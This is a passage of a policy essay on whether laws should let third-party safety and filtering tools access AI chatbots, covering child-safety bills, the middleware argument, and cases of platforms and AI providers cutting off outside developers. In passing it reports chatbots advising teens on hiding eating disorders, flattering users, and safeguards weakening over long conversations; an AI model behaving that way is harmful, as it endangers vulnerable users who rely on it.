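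California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots but does not require operators to connect a parent's chosen software. It defines companion chatbots broadly, as systems that can meet a person's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed by a violation can sue.

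State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the law, followed it in 2026 with SB 300, on sexual content in chatbot conversations with minors, and SB 867, which proposed a four-year pause on sales of toys with companion chatbots. Both bills were meant to regulate what companies may offer children, not to give outside safety tools access.

### Broader access laws

The idea behind Sammy's Law is older than today's chatbots and originally covered adults too. Warner also sponsored the ACCESS Act, a competition bill first introduced in the Senate in 2019. It would have let users of large communications platforms appoint an outside agent registered with the FTC to manage their interactions, content and settings on the same terms as the users themselves. H.R. 2657 borrows the outside agent and the registration requirement and applies them to children.

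The ACCESS Act, which Congress never passed, would have helped adults who wanted to use a third-party filter on a platform. Its drafters had social networks and messaging services in mind, and it is unclear whether a chatbot would have counted as a communications platform.

Utah's Digital Choice Act, signed in 2025 and effective July 1, 2026, requires social media companies to let people move their data and connections to other services. It also makes them provide interfaces through which different services can exchange users' content. The law is meant to help people switch social networks without losing their friends. It does little to help a parent who wants to monitor ChatGPT, because it covers services built around content that users share with one another.

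The European Union's Digital Markets Act comes closer. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large technology companies that the European Commission has designated. Gatekeepers must give each user, and any third party the user authorises, free, continuous, real-time access to the user's data. This resembles the read access in account delegation, but the Act doesn't require gatekeepers to let third parties control settings or check replies before delivery.

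The duty also covers only the services for which the Commission has designated a company. The 2022 law lists categories such as search engines, social networks and virtual assistants, but it has no separate category for AI chatbots. The Commission would have to fit a chatbot into one of the existing categories before a monitoring company could rely on the rule.

European privacy law gives people a more general right to move the data they have given one company to another. A company normally has a month to respond, which is far too long for a safety alert. The right also covers a child's prompts more clearly than the chatbot's replies.

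The EU's AI Act applies directly to AI providers, but it requires other kinds of openness. Providers of general-purpose models have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to firms that build on their models. The Commission can demand access to a model, including through an API, so that it or independent experts it appoints can evaluate the model. The Act doesn't require a provider to connect a family's safety tool, and it doesn't guarantee a toolmaker continued use of a model's API. None of these American and European measures gives makers of AI safety tools a right to fair developer access.

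The California State Assembly's idea of requiring major platforms to provide standard interfaces for parental-control tools could go further than Sammy's Law, which requires a common data format but lets each platform design its own interface. Under Sammy's Law, a safety company might need to build and maintain a separate connection for every service. A standard interface would reduce that work and make it easier for small safety companies to compete with established ones.

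The Assembly's idea is only a suggestion, and its usefulness would depend on how California defined "major platform." If the definition included stand-alone chatbots, California could require access that Sammy's Law does not. If Congress passed Sammy's Law, California could probably keep the rule for chatbots but would lose it for large social networks.

### Why lawmakers prefer first-party duties

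There are some good reasons for the strong preference for first-party duties. An AI provider already has both sides of the conversation, so it can stop a harmful reply before a child sees it, and no second company needs a copy. A legal duty can also protect every child on the service, including those whose parents have never heard of monitoring apps. Under account delegation, someone in the family has to choose a tool, set it up and often pay for it.

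Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, criticises lawmakers for copying age checks, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media bills. She also warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. Her criticism is a reason for caution about simply adding the word "chatbot" to Sammy's Law, although it isn't aimed at account delegation. Several of that bill's rules, though sensible for messages between people, fit conversations with a machine badly.

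Supporters of access can reply that first-party duties protect children only from the dangers that lawmakers or companies have thought to include. The KIDS Act's chatbot rules leave out eating disorders. OpenAI's parental controls had no alerts about eating disorders for almost a year, and the company can change its alerts again. A parent who noticed the problem before OpenAI added those alerts could have bought a tool that looked for it, if the tool had been able to read the conversations.

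A girl who gets a warning in ChatGPT can also ask another chatbot. If both chatbots had to accept outside tools, the maker of her family's monitoring tool could notice a pattern that neither AI company would see alone. Family accounts under the CHATBOT Act wouldn't show that pattern, since a parent would have to check each company's controls separately.

Better first-party duties would answer part of this objection. Congress could add eating disorders to the KIDS Act with a few words, which would be much simpler than creating a register of safety companies and a system of yearly audits. But first-party duties also have critics. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told senators that some of the bills, particularly the Kids Online Safety Act and the CHATBOT Act, "fall short of their intended goals" and raise constitutional problems, K-12 Dive reported.

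The two approaches can also work together, and the CHATBOT Act could make account delegation easier. A company that had built a way for parents to follow a child's conversations would already have part of what it needs to let an authorised tool read them. It would also have abandoned the position, which OpenAI now holds, that parents shouldn't see transcripts. The remaining dispute would be over whether a parent may pass that access to another company, and what that company must do to qualify. Sammy's Law has detailed rules on registration, deletion and disclosure that lawmakers could adapt, but they would need to add a test of whether the tools work.

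## What is the middleware argument, and does it fit AI?

The idea that outsiders should be able to filter what a large online service shows its users is older than ChatGPT. The people who developed it wanted to limit the political power of social media companies and mostly had adults in mind. Supporters of an access mandate for AI can use the same argument, but chatbots differ from social networks in ways that weaken some parts of it and strengthen others.

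### From protocols to middleware

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, made an early version of the case in *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A protocol is a shared set of technical rules that anyone can build on, as with email. Someone with a Gmail address can read her messages in Microsoft Outlook, add a tool from a third company, or move to another provider and still write to the same people. Facebook and Twitter each belong to one company, and a person who leaves can no longer easily reach the people who stay.

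Masnick wanted social media to work more like email. Anyone could write a filter for the same pool of posts, and users would choose among the filters. Someone who cared about civil liberties might subscribe to one from the American Civil Liberties Union and change any settings she disliked. When the big platforms banned the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones under public pressure, his supporters accused them of political bias. Masnick argued that with competing filters, many people would have blocked Jones much earlier while his fans went on listening, and no company would have had to decide for everyone. Masnick (2019) reported that Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, cited the essay when he announced Bluesky, a project to explore rebuilding Twitter on open standards. Bluesky later became a separate social network.

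In January 2020, Stanford University's Program on Democracy and the Internet convened a working group, led by Francis Fukuyama, to study the power of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple (*Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*). The group proposed a less radical change than Masnick's. The platforms would stay as they were, but independent companies would add "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers" (the group's definition of middleware, quoted in Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024, *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*). A middleware company might fact-check tweets, rank a Facebook feed differently, or move American-made goods up an Amazon search. Fukuyama told ProMarket (2020) that he thought this would work better than antitrust remedies.

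### The argument in four steps

The argument has four premises:

1. A few companies control much of what the public sees.
2. Neither a company nor a government should hold that much power over speech.
3. People want different things from what they read.
4. If users could choose among independent filters, many organisations would share the power.

An essay by Fukuyama and two colleagues, excerpted in Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology*, compares the platforms' power to a loaded weapon on a table. The people who run the platforms today may never misuse that power, but someone with worse intentions could gain control of it, so the managers' good behaviour isn't enough protection. Strict government rules on content would only transfer the power to officials. Fukuyama told Stanford HAI that his group wanted to reduce the platforms' power without creating a new authority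 to rid politics of falsehoods.

Middleware could succeed on Fukuyama's terms as long as users chose their filters freely, even if every filter made more mistakes than Facebook does. But parents who buy a monitoring app want it to notice when their child is in danger, and a wide choice of apps is little help if none of them can do that.

The middleware proposals also assume that people pick filters for themselves, but with parental tools, a parent chooses for a child. A father who monitors his 15-year-old daughter's chats gains power over her. His responsibility for her as a parent may justify that, but this justification has little to do with worries about Facebook's influence on elections.

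The original argument therefore best supports tools that adults choose for their own use. Of the three duties, it supports in-line filtering most directly, because a filter has to sit between the service and the reader to change what the reader sees. Lawmakers have usually written the idea into bills as delegation, as in the ACCESS Act. A New York bill, S6686, would have gone further by giving users' chosen agents read and write access to a wide range of data, including feeds and recommendations. In 2024, Hogg and colleagues described both proposals as apparently dormant.

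### Keller's four problems

Daphne Keller, an internet law specialist at Stanford, saw middleware as one of the few ways to curb platform power that American free-speech law would allow. But in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), she listed four problems its supporters had to solve first: whether outsiders could process so much data, how everyone would get paid, who would bear the cost of judging content, and what would happen to the private data of users' friends.

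Hogg and colleagues, who wrote up a 2024 symposium on middleware, took the technical problem seriously. People publish perhaps 500 million posts a day on X. A company that wanted to replace X's ranking would have to collect and search them all in a fraction of a second whenever a user opened the app, which is far beyond a small start-up's means. Bluesky eases the problem by letting a few large services index the posts for many small ones. A platform could instead run the middleware company's code on its own servers. User data would stay there, but the platform would have to become a kind of cloud-computing company.

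A filter that only hides or labels posts has a much easier job, because it needs to check only the few posts that the platform has picked for one user. Researchers already rearrange feeds in this way for experiments, without the platforms' permission.

Funding middleware is a harder problem. Middleware companies could charge subscriptions, take a share of advertising revenue or rely on grants. Fukuyama thought the government might have to make platforms share their advertising revenue. In 2021, NewsGuard was the only company he could point to that rated the accuracy of content, and its browser add-on scored more than 6,000 news sources. Hogg and colleagues accept that most people rarely change their default settings. They found the strongest demand among people with a particular need, such as targets of harassment who paid for Block Party, a tool for blocking Twitter accounts in bulk.

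Even a company with customers has to do the work of judging content. Bluesky lets outside groups label posts as, say, hate speech or gore, and each user decides whether to hide the labeled posts. Some of these groups struggled with the number of requests, and some disbanded over disagreements.

### Would chosen filters deepen division?

The most common criticism of middleware, according to Hogg and colleagues, is that people might choose filters that confirm what they already believe. In the extreme case, a conspiracy movement could run its own feed. Several critics argued in *The Future of Platform Power* that middleware wouldn't stem the flow of toxic content. A filter also protects only the person who uses it. If a woman hides a false rumour about herself, her neighbours can still read it.

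Masnick expected most popular filters to exclude extremists, who could still talk to each other but would find it harder to recruit. Fukuyama, in his reply in *The Future of Platform Power*, said three of his critics had overlooked how illegitimate it would be to use public or private power to suppress extremist content. His answer will persuade people who already share his view of free speech, but it doesn't show that middleware would make society less divided.

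Hogg and colleagues offer a more practical reply. Researchers could measure whether a filter tends to promote posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Regulators or standards bodies could then warn users about filters that score badly, or refuse to certify them. But someone has to choose the measure and set the pass mark. Hogg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest industry groups or panels of citizens, though whoever did it would hold some of the central control that middleware was meant to break up.

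### A feed selects, but a chatbot writes

A social media feed consists of selected posts, mostly by other people, whereas a chatbot produces new text for one reader. When a child uses a general-purpose AI assistant, no other person is in the conversation. Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, argues that this undermines thirty years of thinking about children's online safety, which has centred on the question "Who is talking to your child?"

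Hinduja, a criminologist who studies cyberbullying, published a national study with Justin Patchin in 2026 in which nearly half of teenage users of conversational chatbots reported at least one harmful experience. These included manipulation, misinformation, pressure to reveal secrets and the promotion of self-harm.

This difference solves some of Keller's problems. An outside filter for a chatbot has to keep up with one conversation at a time rather than half a billion posts a day. Friends' privacy is less of a concern, except in group chats or when users type about other people. A chatbot filter can also protect its user more completely. If it blocks a list of tricks for skipping meals, the girl who asked for the list doesn't see it, and no wider audience is reading that reply elsewhere.

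On Bluesky, one person can label a post for every subscriber who comes across it. A chatbot's replies are new each time, so a filter has to judge each one separately. That practically rules out human labellers and makes the filter depend on automatic classifiers. Parents already pay for monitoring apps, so a market for children's tools exists, but it is less clear that many adults would pay for a filter on their own chatbot.

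A chatbot filter also has much less content to choose from than a social network's filter. Suppose a man thinks his chatbot flatters him. On a social network, a different filter could show him more posts by people who disagree with him, because those posts already exist. In a chat, the filter has only the one flattering reply. It could block the reply, cut the praise, or ask another model to write a new answer, in which case he would in effect be using a different chatbot.

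### Who should decide what a chatbot says?

Fukuyama objected to companies having the power to decide which citizens are heard on their platforms. When a chatbot advises a girl on hiding an eating disorder, the advice comes from the company's own product, not from another citizen trying to reach her. It is therefore reasonable to expect the company to prevent such advice for every user. This is a strong argument for first-party controls, and the middleware argument doesn't counter it.

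Masnick assumed that most of the content people fight over falls in a grey area, and he expected the police to keep dealing with clearly illegal material. Much of what worries parents about chatbots is legal, but people disagree little about it. For example, few families want their children to get tips on starving themselves.

The middleware argument is more convincing on subjects where reasonable people disagree, such as politics, religion and sex education. It may be stronger for chatbots than for social media, because a feed can show a reader opinions from several people, while a chatbot usually gives one answer, and the company that trained it has a lot of influence over that answer.

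People want different things from a chatbot, as the argument assumes, but chatbots already let users act on many of these preferences directly. The man who dislikes flattery can ask for blunt criticism, and a user who finds talk of dieting upsetting can tell the chatbot to avoid it. Social media feeds offer much less control. Hogg and colleagues point out that people can reject individual posts and choose whom to follow, but otherwise have to hope the platform guesses what they want.

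A weakness of instructions to a chatbot is that the user can take them back. A woman recovering from an eating disorder might want a block that she can't remove by typing a sentence late at night. A third-party filter could provide this if removing it took a day or required a friend's agreement. An AI provider could build the same delay into its own settings, but an in-line filtering duty would let her get it from a third party even if the provider chose not to offer it.

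Some AI products are closer to social media. Hinduja thinks that companion apps, which simulate a lasting relationship, need their own rules. In his data, 60% of teenage users turned to conversational AI for friendship and 49% for emotional support. Group chats bring other people back into the conversation. Denver's public schools blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2025–26, partly because a new feature for chats of up to 20 people might lead to cyberbullying. Hinduja thinks such features deserve scrutiny but don't justify treating every AI tool as a threat. His proposals, which would mostly improve first-party controls, include protective settings that are on by default, independent audits, and safety tests that cover long conversations.

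### What an outside filter can't change

AI developers train some safety behaviour into the model itself, such as refusing certain requests or suggesting a helpline when a user shows signs of distress. The results are spread across the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. An outside filter works only on the text that goes into and comes out of the model.

A filter can only add limits to a model's answers. If a model refuses to answer an adult's question about drugs, the filter has no answer to pass on. On a social network, by contrast, a new filter can also loosen the rules, because the platform still holds the posts it ranked low. People who think AI companies censor too much would therefore gain little from middleware and would do better to switch to another model.

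A filter also cannot fix the model itself. If a chatbot tends to agree with whatever a depressed user tells it, a filter can block the worst replies, but the next reply will come from the same model. The user might get a series of blocked messages instead of the better conversation he needed.

Safety tools that can only block replies avoid one objection critics raise to social media middleware, that some users will choose filters that let in more abuse. The concern would return if a law also let outside tools rewrite replies. A political group could then offer a tool that made any chatbot repeat its views, perhaps without the user noticing. A law limited to blocking would avoid this, but it would also stop a tool from removing one dangerous sentence from an otherwise useful answer.

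A separate filter may be most useful in long conversations. Hinduja discusses the case of Adam Raine, a teenager whose conversations with ChatGPT reportedly began with homework and became much more personal over several months. The chatbot's safeguards appeared to work early in a session and weaken later. A filter that checks each new message separately is less likely to weaken as the conversation goes on, although it may miss a danger that only becomes clear over many messages. The provider can run such a filter too, but an outside filter has the added benefit that its maker doesn't earn money from keeping the user in the chat.

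### Can people simply switch?

The middleware argument depends on users finding it hard to leave a platform. People stay on a social network they dislike because their friends are there, so a choice of filters gives them an alternative to leaving. Most people wouldn't lose touch with friends by leaving a chatbot, and someone who dislikes ChatGPT's answers can easily ask Claude or Gemini the same question.

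AI providers are trying to make it harder for users to leave. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, argue that the models are becoming interchangeable and that providers now compete by storing what they learn about each user. ChatGPT can remember that someone has a child or an ADHD diagnosis and use that in later replies. A user who leaves could lose months or years of this memory. That loss matters, but it is probably smaller than losing touch with friends, and a user can rebuild some of the memory by telling the new chatbot about herself.

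The market is still concentrated. In 2025, Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to AI models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited in *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026). But OpenAI had about half of the market at the end of 2023, so even the largest company can lose its lead within two years. These figures cover business spending, not the public's use of chatbots.

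For adults, easy switching between chatbots is a good substitute for many kinds of middleware. It doesn't help parents much, because a teenager whose chatbot is monitored can switch to one her parents don't monitor.

### Neutrality for model providers

Some competition experts have made a newer argument that applies directly to AI. They worry more about the businesses that build products on someone else's model than about what users see. Their argument supports fair access for developers.

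Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to ban AI providers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or quality of service. The rule would cover advantages a provider gives to its own products and to companies it has invested in. It would also stop providers from using confidential information about a customer's app to build a competing one. They took their main clause from the Communications Act of 1934 and note that English courts have applied a similar duty to innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century. Their main example is Anthropic's decision to cut off the coding tool Windsurf.

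Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make the same case in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, comparing AI models to railways and telegraph lines. They also report that the European Commission decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services. That decision makes European toolmakers less likely to get help from the law soon.

The neutrality argument fits safety companies fairly well. OpenAI runs its own parental controls and also sells access to models that a monitoring company might use to analyse children's messages. If that company became a serious competitor or published embarrassing findings about ChatGPT, OpenAI would have a motive to cut it off. Under a neutrality law, OpenAI could not do so for either of those reasons alone.

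But the model bill has two gaps that matter for safety tools. First, it compares a customer's treatment with that of similar customers, so a provider might be able to refuse all monitoring companies equally. A monitoring company could argue that the provider was favouring its own parental controls, but it might have to persuade a court. Second, the bill lets providers act against malicious or illegal activity. A company that tests a filter may send a model thousands of questions about suicide or weapons, which can look much like misuse. A law written for safety tools would need to protect such testing explicitly.

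Some experts doubt that AI needs such rules, because any company that abuses its lead can quickly lose customers to a better model. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of short-lived monopolies can still do lasting damage, since a start-up may not survive the months while it depends on the current leader. The danger is perhaps smaller for a monitoring company, which could move to another provider or to an open-weight model. But it would have to test its software again, and families might miss alerts in the meantime. A required notice period would remove much of this risk without a full neutrality law.

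### Open protocols

Moure and colleagues want users to control the information that AI companies store about them. Their proposal builds on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free standard from Anthropic that lets an AI application request data or actions from outside services. For example, a chatbot could use MCP to look up a file in Google Drive. By August 2025, developers had built more than 5,000 connectors for MCP, and OpenAI and Google had said they would support it.

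Information now mostly flows into the chatbot. Moure and colleagues want it to flow out too, so that a user could let another company's software read her conversation history and the chatbot's memory of her. They would require major AI providers to offer this free to accredited developers. They noted in 2025 that OpenAI didn't let developers read a user's ChatGPT memories even if the user agreed.

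Among the competition proposals, this one is the closest match to account delegation, although its main purpose is to help people move between AI products. A safety monitor could use the same channel that a rival chatbot would. The proposal is weaker on changing settings. It also calls for permission to take actions, but its examples are tasks like sending an email or scheduling a meeting, not setting a teenager's quiet hours. And it relies on the user's own consent, so it wouldn't settle whether a parent could give permission for a child.

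MCP wouldn't provide in-line filtering by itself, because in the usual set-up the AI model decides when to call an outside tool. A safety filter connected this way would receive a dangerous reply only if the model sent it for checking, and the filter would be less useful if the model had already detected the danger.

### Personal AI agents

Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the Knowmebots*, proposes a more ambitious form of middleware, in which each person would have her own AI agent. The agent would deal with the large companies' AI systems for her and could question or challenge their decisions. Whitt calls the connection this requires "vertical AI interop" and says engineers still have to develop the standards for it.

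If people talked to their own agent and the agent passed their questions to a large model, it could filter every reply before showing it to them. This would achieve much the same result as in-line filtering without putting an outside company's software inside ChatGPT. The agent's maker would mainly need dependable API access to models, so the proposal supports fair developer access more than the other duties. However, people would have to use the agent instead of the ChatGPT app. A careful adult might switch, but a teenager who wanted to avoid a filter would keep the app.

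Whitt also argues that the companies behind these agents should owe their users legal duties of care and loyalty. Otherwise a company could claim that its agent represents the user while secretly running it for someone else. The same rule would suit third-party safety tools for adults. For children, a law would first have to specify whether the tool's provider owes loyalty to the child who uses the chatbot or to the parent who pays. The Senate version of Sammy's Law divides that loyalty between the two, since a teenager chooses the tool and her parent gets the warnings.

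## What happened when platforms closed their interfaces?

Facebook, Twitter, Reddit, Apple and Google have restricted what outside software can do on their services, and AI providers have started to do the same. The companies usually gave privacy, security or cost as the reason, while critics suspected they wanted to remove competitors. Safety tools were rarely the main target, but several shut down or lost features because the companies wrote the new prices and rules with other customers in mind.

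### Facebook and its users' friends

Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007. For years, people who installed an app could give it their friends' information as well as their own, usually without the friends knowing. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used this access for a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The data covered 87 million Facebook users, as the Cato Institute recalls in its criticism of Sammy's Law, or more than 300 for each person who took the quiz.

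Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop apps from collecting friends' data, and existing apps lost that access a year later. The change protected people who had never agreed to share anything, but it came too late for those whose data Kogan had already collected. After newspapers exposed the affair in March 2018, Facebook also restricted what apps could read from groups, events and pages. Researchers who studied public pages through these interfaces lost access to data too.

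Facebook didn't treat all developers alike. In December 2018, a British parliamentary committee published internal Facebook emails, and its chairman concluded from them that the company had let selected companies, including Airbnb and Netflix, keep access to data about users' friends after 2015. Facebook replied that the documents gave a misleading picture and that any extensions were short. In a January 2013 exchange, an employee proposed cutting off Vine, a video app Twitter had launched that day, from the tool that helped its users find their Facebook friends. Mark Zuckerberg approved, and neither he nor the employee mentioned privacy.

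In 2021, Facebook acted against Unfollow Everything, a free browser extension by the British developer Louis Barclay that used no official interface. Facebook lets people unfollow friends without ending the friendship, and unfollowing everyone leaves the news feed almost empty. The extension automated the unfollowing, which can take hours by hand. Barclay wrote in Slate that Facebook closed his accounts and sent him a legal letter demanding that he never again build tools for its services. He then withdrew the extension.

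Facebook relied on its ban on automated use, which helps keep out spammers and companies that copy profiles in bulk. But Barclay's extension only changed the settings of people who had chosen to install it. It was in effect a settings manager, and an account delegation duty would probably have protected it if Barclay had met the conditions for registration. The question in a later lawsuit was whether existing American law already protects such a tool.

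In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool it had bought in 2016. Journalists and researchers had used it to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 American election campaign, a New York Times reporter used it to publish daily lists of the most popular links. Right-wing commentators often dominated these lists, which annoyed some Facebook executives. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, contains some data that CrowdTangle lacked, but it is open only to approved researchers at universities and non-profit organisations, so most newsrooms lost access. Because CrowdTangle was a tool for studying a platform and didn't protect individual users, its closure is better evidence of how companies treat critics than of how they treat safety tools.

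### Twitter's prices

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In January 2023, the company cut off Tweetbot, Twitterrific and other independent apps for reading Twitter. About two weeks later, it announced that it would end free access to its API on February 9 (Hendrix, 2023, *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*). Musk said "bot scammers & opinion manipulators" were abusing free access and suggested a fee of about $100 a month, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says Twitter's free API is 'being abused badly'*.

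Fortune (2023) reported that Musk, after complaints from people who ran popular automated accounts, promised free "write-only" access for bots with good content, which would let them post but not read. This didn't help safety companies, because an anti-harassment tool has to read the messages its user receives.

One of those companies was Block Party, which Tracy Chou had launched after being harassed online. Its software moved replies from likely harassers into a separate folder for the user to review later. Under its previous owners, Twitter gave Block Party data for free and got an anti-harassment tool without paying engineers to build it.

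When that contract expired, Twitter wanted $42,000 a month for enough data to keep the app running, Chou told TIME. But in the podcast interview *Tracy Chou, founder of Block Party*, she said even that tier would not have covered the company's needs. Block Party couldn't pay, and it suspended its Twitter product indefinitely on May 31, 2023.

The filters and block lists stopped working, though users could still log in and view their old folders. Block Party (2023) told them that most other safety tools for Twitter had also shut down, and suggested using Twitter's own settings to mute notifications from certain types of account. Muting hides the abuse from the user but doesn't collect the messages, which a woman who receives threats may need as a record for the police.

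Chou believed that Twitter had set its prices for AI companies, which wanted large amounts of text to train their models. Block Party also needed a lot of data, so it faced the same prices. If she was right, Twitter hadn't made an exception for anti-harassment tools, but it had no particular wish to get rid of them.

Block Party survived by changing its product. Its new browser extension, Privacy Party, didn't require buying data from Twitter. It helped people tighten their privacy settings on several social networks, which could reduce the risk of harassment, but it didn't replace the filter that sorted abusive replies as they arrived.

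### Reddit's exemption

Reddit raised its prices the same year for a similar reason. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit didn't need to give the value of its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. Developers would pay $12,000 for every 50 million requests. TIME reported that the developer of Apollo, the most popular independent app for reading Reddit, estimated the app would owe about $20 million a year. Apollo closed on June 30, 2023, after thousands of Reddit communities went private in protest.

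Unlike Twitter, Reddit exempted moderation tools from the new prices, along with non-commercial apps for people with disabilities. Reddit relies on volunteer moderators, so it had an interest in keeping their software running. The exemption shows that a company can charge AI developers for bulk data without charging safety tools the same price.

The exemption still left gaps. Many moderators had worked from their phones through Apollo or similar apps, which didn't qualify. In May 2023, Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an archive that moderators used to search old and deleted posts. The archive later returned for moderators Reddit had approved. Reddit could still close other routes, and on May 30, 2026, it blocked anonymous access to the machine-readable version of its pages, which broke software that connected Anthropic's Claude to Reddit, according to Sun Media's *科技巨頭紛祭API存取限制 AI代理戰爭掀新篇章*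 (2026).

### Apple and parental-control apps

Apple's dispute with the makers of parental-control apps is probably the closest precedent for the monitoring of chatbots. The iPhone once had few parental controls of its own. Companies such as Qustodio, Kidslox and OurPact worked around its limits with mobile device management (MDM), which Apple had created to let employers control company phones. After a parent installed the necessary profile on a child's phone, an app could, for example, hide games at bedtime.

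In September 2018, Apple released Screen Time, its own free tool for limiting phone use. Over the next few months, Apple removed several competing apps from the App Store or made them drop features. In April 2019, The New York Times reported, using figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps.

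Apple cited security, pointing out that MDM could give an outside company access to a child's location, browsing history and email accounts. This was a serious risk, and few parents would have understood what they were installing. But Apple had accepted these apps for years, and it acted against them only around the time it released its own product, Screen Time. Some families found Screen Time a poor substitute because a parent needed an iPhone to manage it remotely. Kidslox and Qustodio complained to the European Commission.

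In June 2019, Apple changed its rules again to let parental-control apps use MDM in limited cases, provided they didn't sell the data, use it for other purposes or disclose it to anyone. This dealt with much of the privacy risk without banning the apps, and Apple could presumably have adopted such a rule before removing any of them.

Apple added an official interface in 2021. With a parent's approval, an outside app can use it to block other apps and set time limits. To protect the child's privacy, Apple gives the outside app coded tokens instead of the names of the apps the child uses. On one device, the interface does part of what account delegation would do for settings, but it doesn't let the outside app read any messages. A parent could use such an app to limit her daughter's time in ChatGPT, but not to find out that her daughter had asked ChatGPT how to skip meals.

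No law specifically required Apple to build this interface, although the company had faced bad publicity and complaints to competition authorities. This is some evidence that a mandate is unnecessary. But families waited three years for it after the removals began, and Apple alone decided what it would include.

### Google and the ad blockers

Google's Chrome browser used to let extensions inspect each request a web page made and decide whether to block it. Ad blockers used this to stop pages from loading advertisements and trackers, which are hidden pieces of code that record what people do online. Manifest V3, a new set of requirements for extensions that Google announced in late 2018, replaced this method for most users. Extensions now give Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance, and Chrome applies them.

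Google said this would improve privacy, security and speed. An extension that blocks by rules doesn't have to see every address a person visits, which is a real advantage. But Google earns most of its money from advertising, so the makers of ad blockers were suspicious. They also objected that malicious extensions could still spy on people, because the new system let extensions observe web traffic. After their protests, Google raised the limit on rules per extension from 30,000 to as many as 330,000.

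Chrome disabled the remaining old extensions in stages between 2024 and 2025. The best known was uBlock Origin, which had tens of millions of users. Its developer had prepared a simpler version, uBlock Origin Lite, that followed the new rules.

The measured loss was smaller than many critics had feared. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos, 2025) compared old and new versions of popular ad blockers on real websites and found no statistically significant fall in ad or tracker blocking. Some new versions blocked slightly more trackers. But an average over many sites can miss other losses. Expert users had fewer ways to customise the new version of uBlock Origin, and it couldn't update its filter lists as freely when advertisers changed their methods.

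In Chrome's new system, the platform itself runs an outside company's filter, an arrangement that Hogg and colleagues considered for social media. Using this arrangement for in-line filtering would be harder in a chatbot than in a browser, because Chrome only has to compare web addresses with a list, whereas a chatbot provider would have to run another company's classifier on every reply. The provider would also control how much computing time the classifier got and which kinds of filter to accept.

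### The end of Perspective

An outside filter can also depend on a large company's technology. Since 2017, Google's Jigsaw unit has offered websites Perspective, a free tool that scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic. News sites and forums used it to decide which comments a moderator should check. Its scores were far from perfect, but a small site could use them without training its own model.

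Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind and that Jigsaw wants to work on new problems. Jigsaw won't help customers move to another service, although it notes that various tools now offer something similar. Some forum operators are considering replacing Perspective with general-purpose language models, which could leave them dependent on an AI provider.

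Researchers will find Perspective API harder to replace. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the service as shared measuring equipment for studying online speech and testing language models. A different classifier gives different scores, so researchers who switch can't easily compare their new results with older ones.

Google doesn't appear to have closed Perspective to hurt anyone. A rule requiring fair developer access wouldn't have saved it, because a company that must treat customers fairly can still shut down an unprofitable service. Toolmakers' best protection is to use an open-weight guardrail model, which keeps working after its developer stops supporting it.

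### AI providers and the companies that build on them

Anthropic's break with Windsurf showed how quickly an AI provider can cut off a customer. Windsurf made a coding agent, and many of its users relied on Claude. On May 5, 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose direct access to Claude models within five days, according to Ramzanali and Rajan.

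An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said more frankly that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also cited a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Neither explanation was about protecting users. Some of Windsurf's customers left for competing products. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and by November 2025 Windsurf was offering Claude models again.

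Five days might be enough to connect a coding tool to a different model, but a monitoring company would probably need longer because it also has to retest its alerts.

In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Like Reddit's exemption, this shows that a company can end a commercial relationship and keep access open for safety work.

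OpenAI gave more notice when it ended a contract with Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. On August 28, 2026, it proposed to stop supplying models on November 12, the latest date the contract allowed, and said it would withhold its new model, Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI didn't trust Elon Musk's companies to follow its terms. It says that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated them, and that Twitter, after he bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI.

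SpaceX also competes with OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that SpaceX had released its own model, Grok 4.5, with Cursor in July. The article adds that European rules on switching between cloud services protect a customer who leaves a provider but not one whom the provider drops.

### Outside tools on Claude subscriptions

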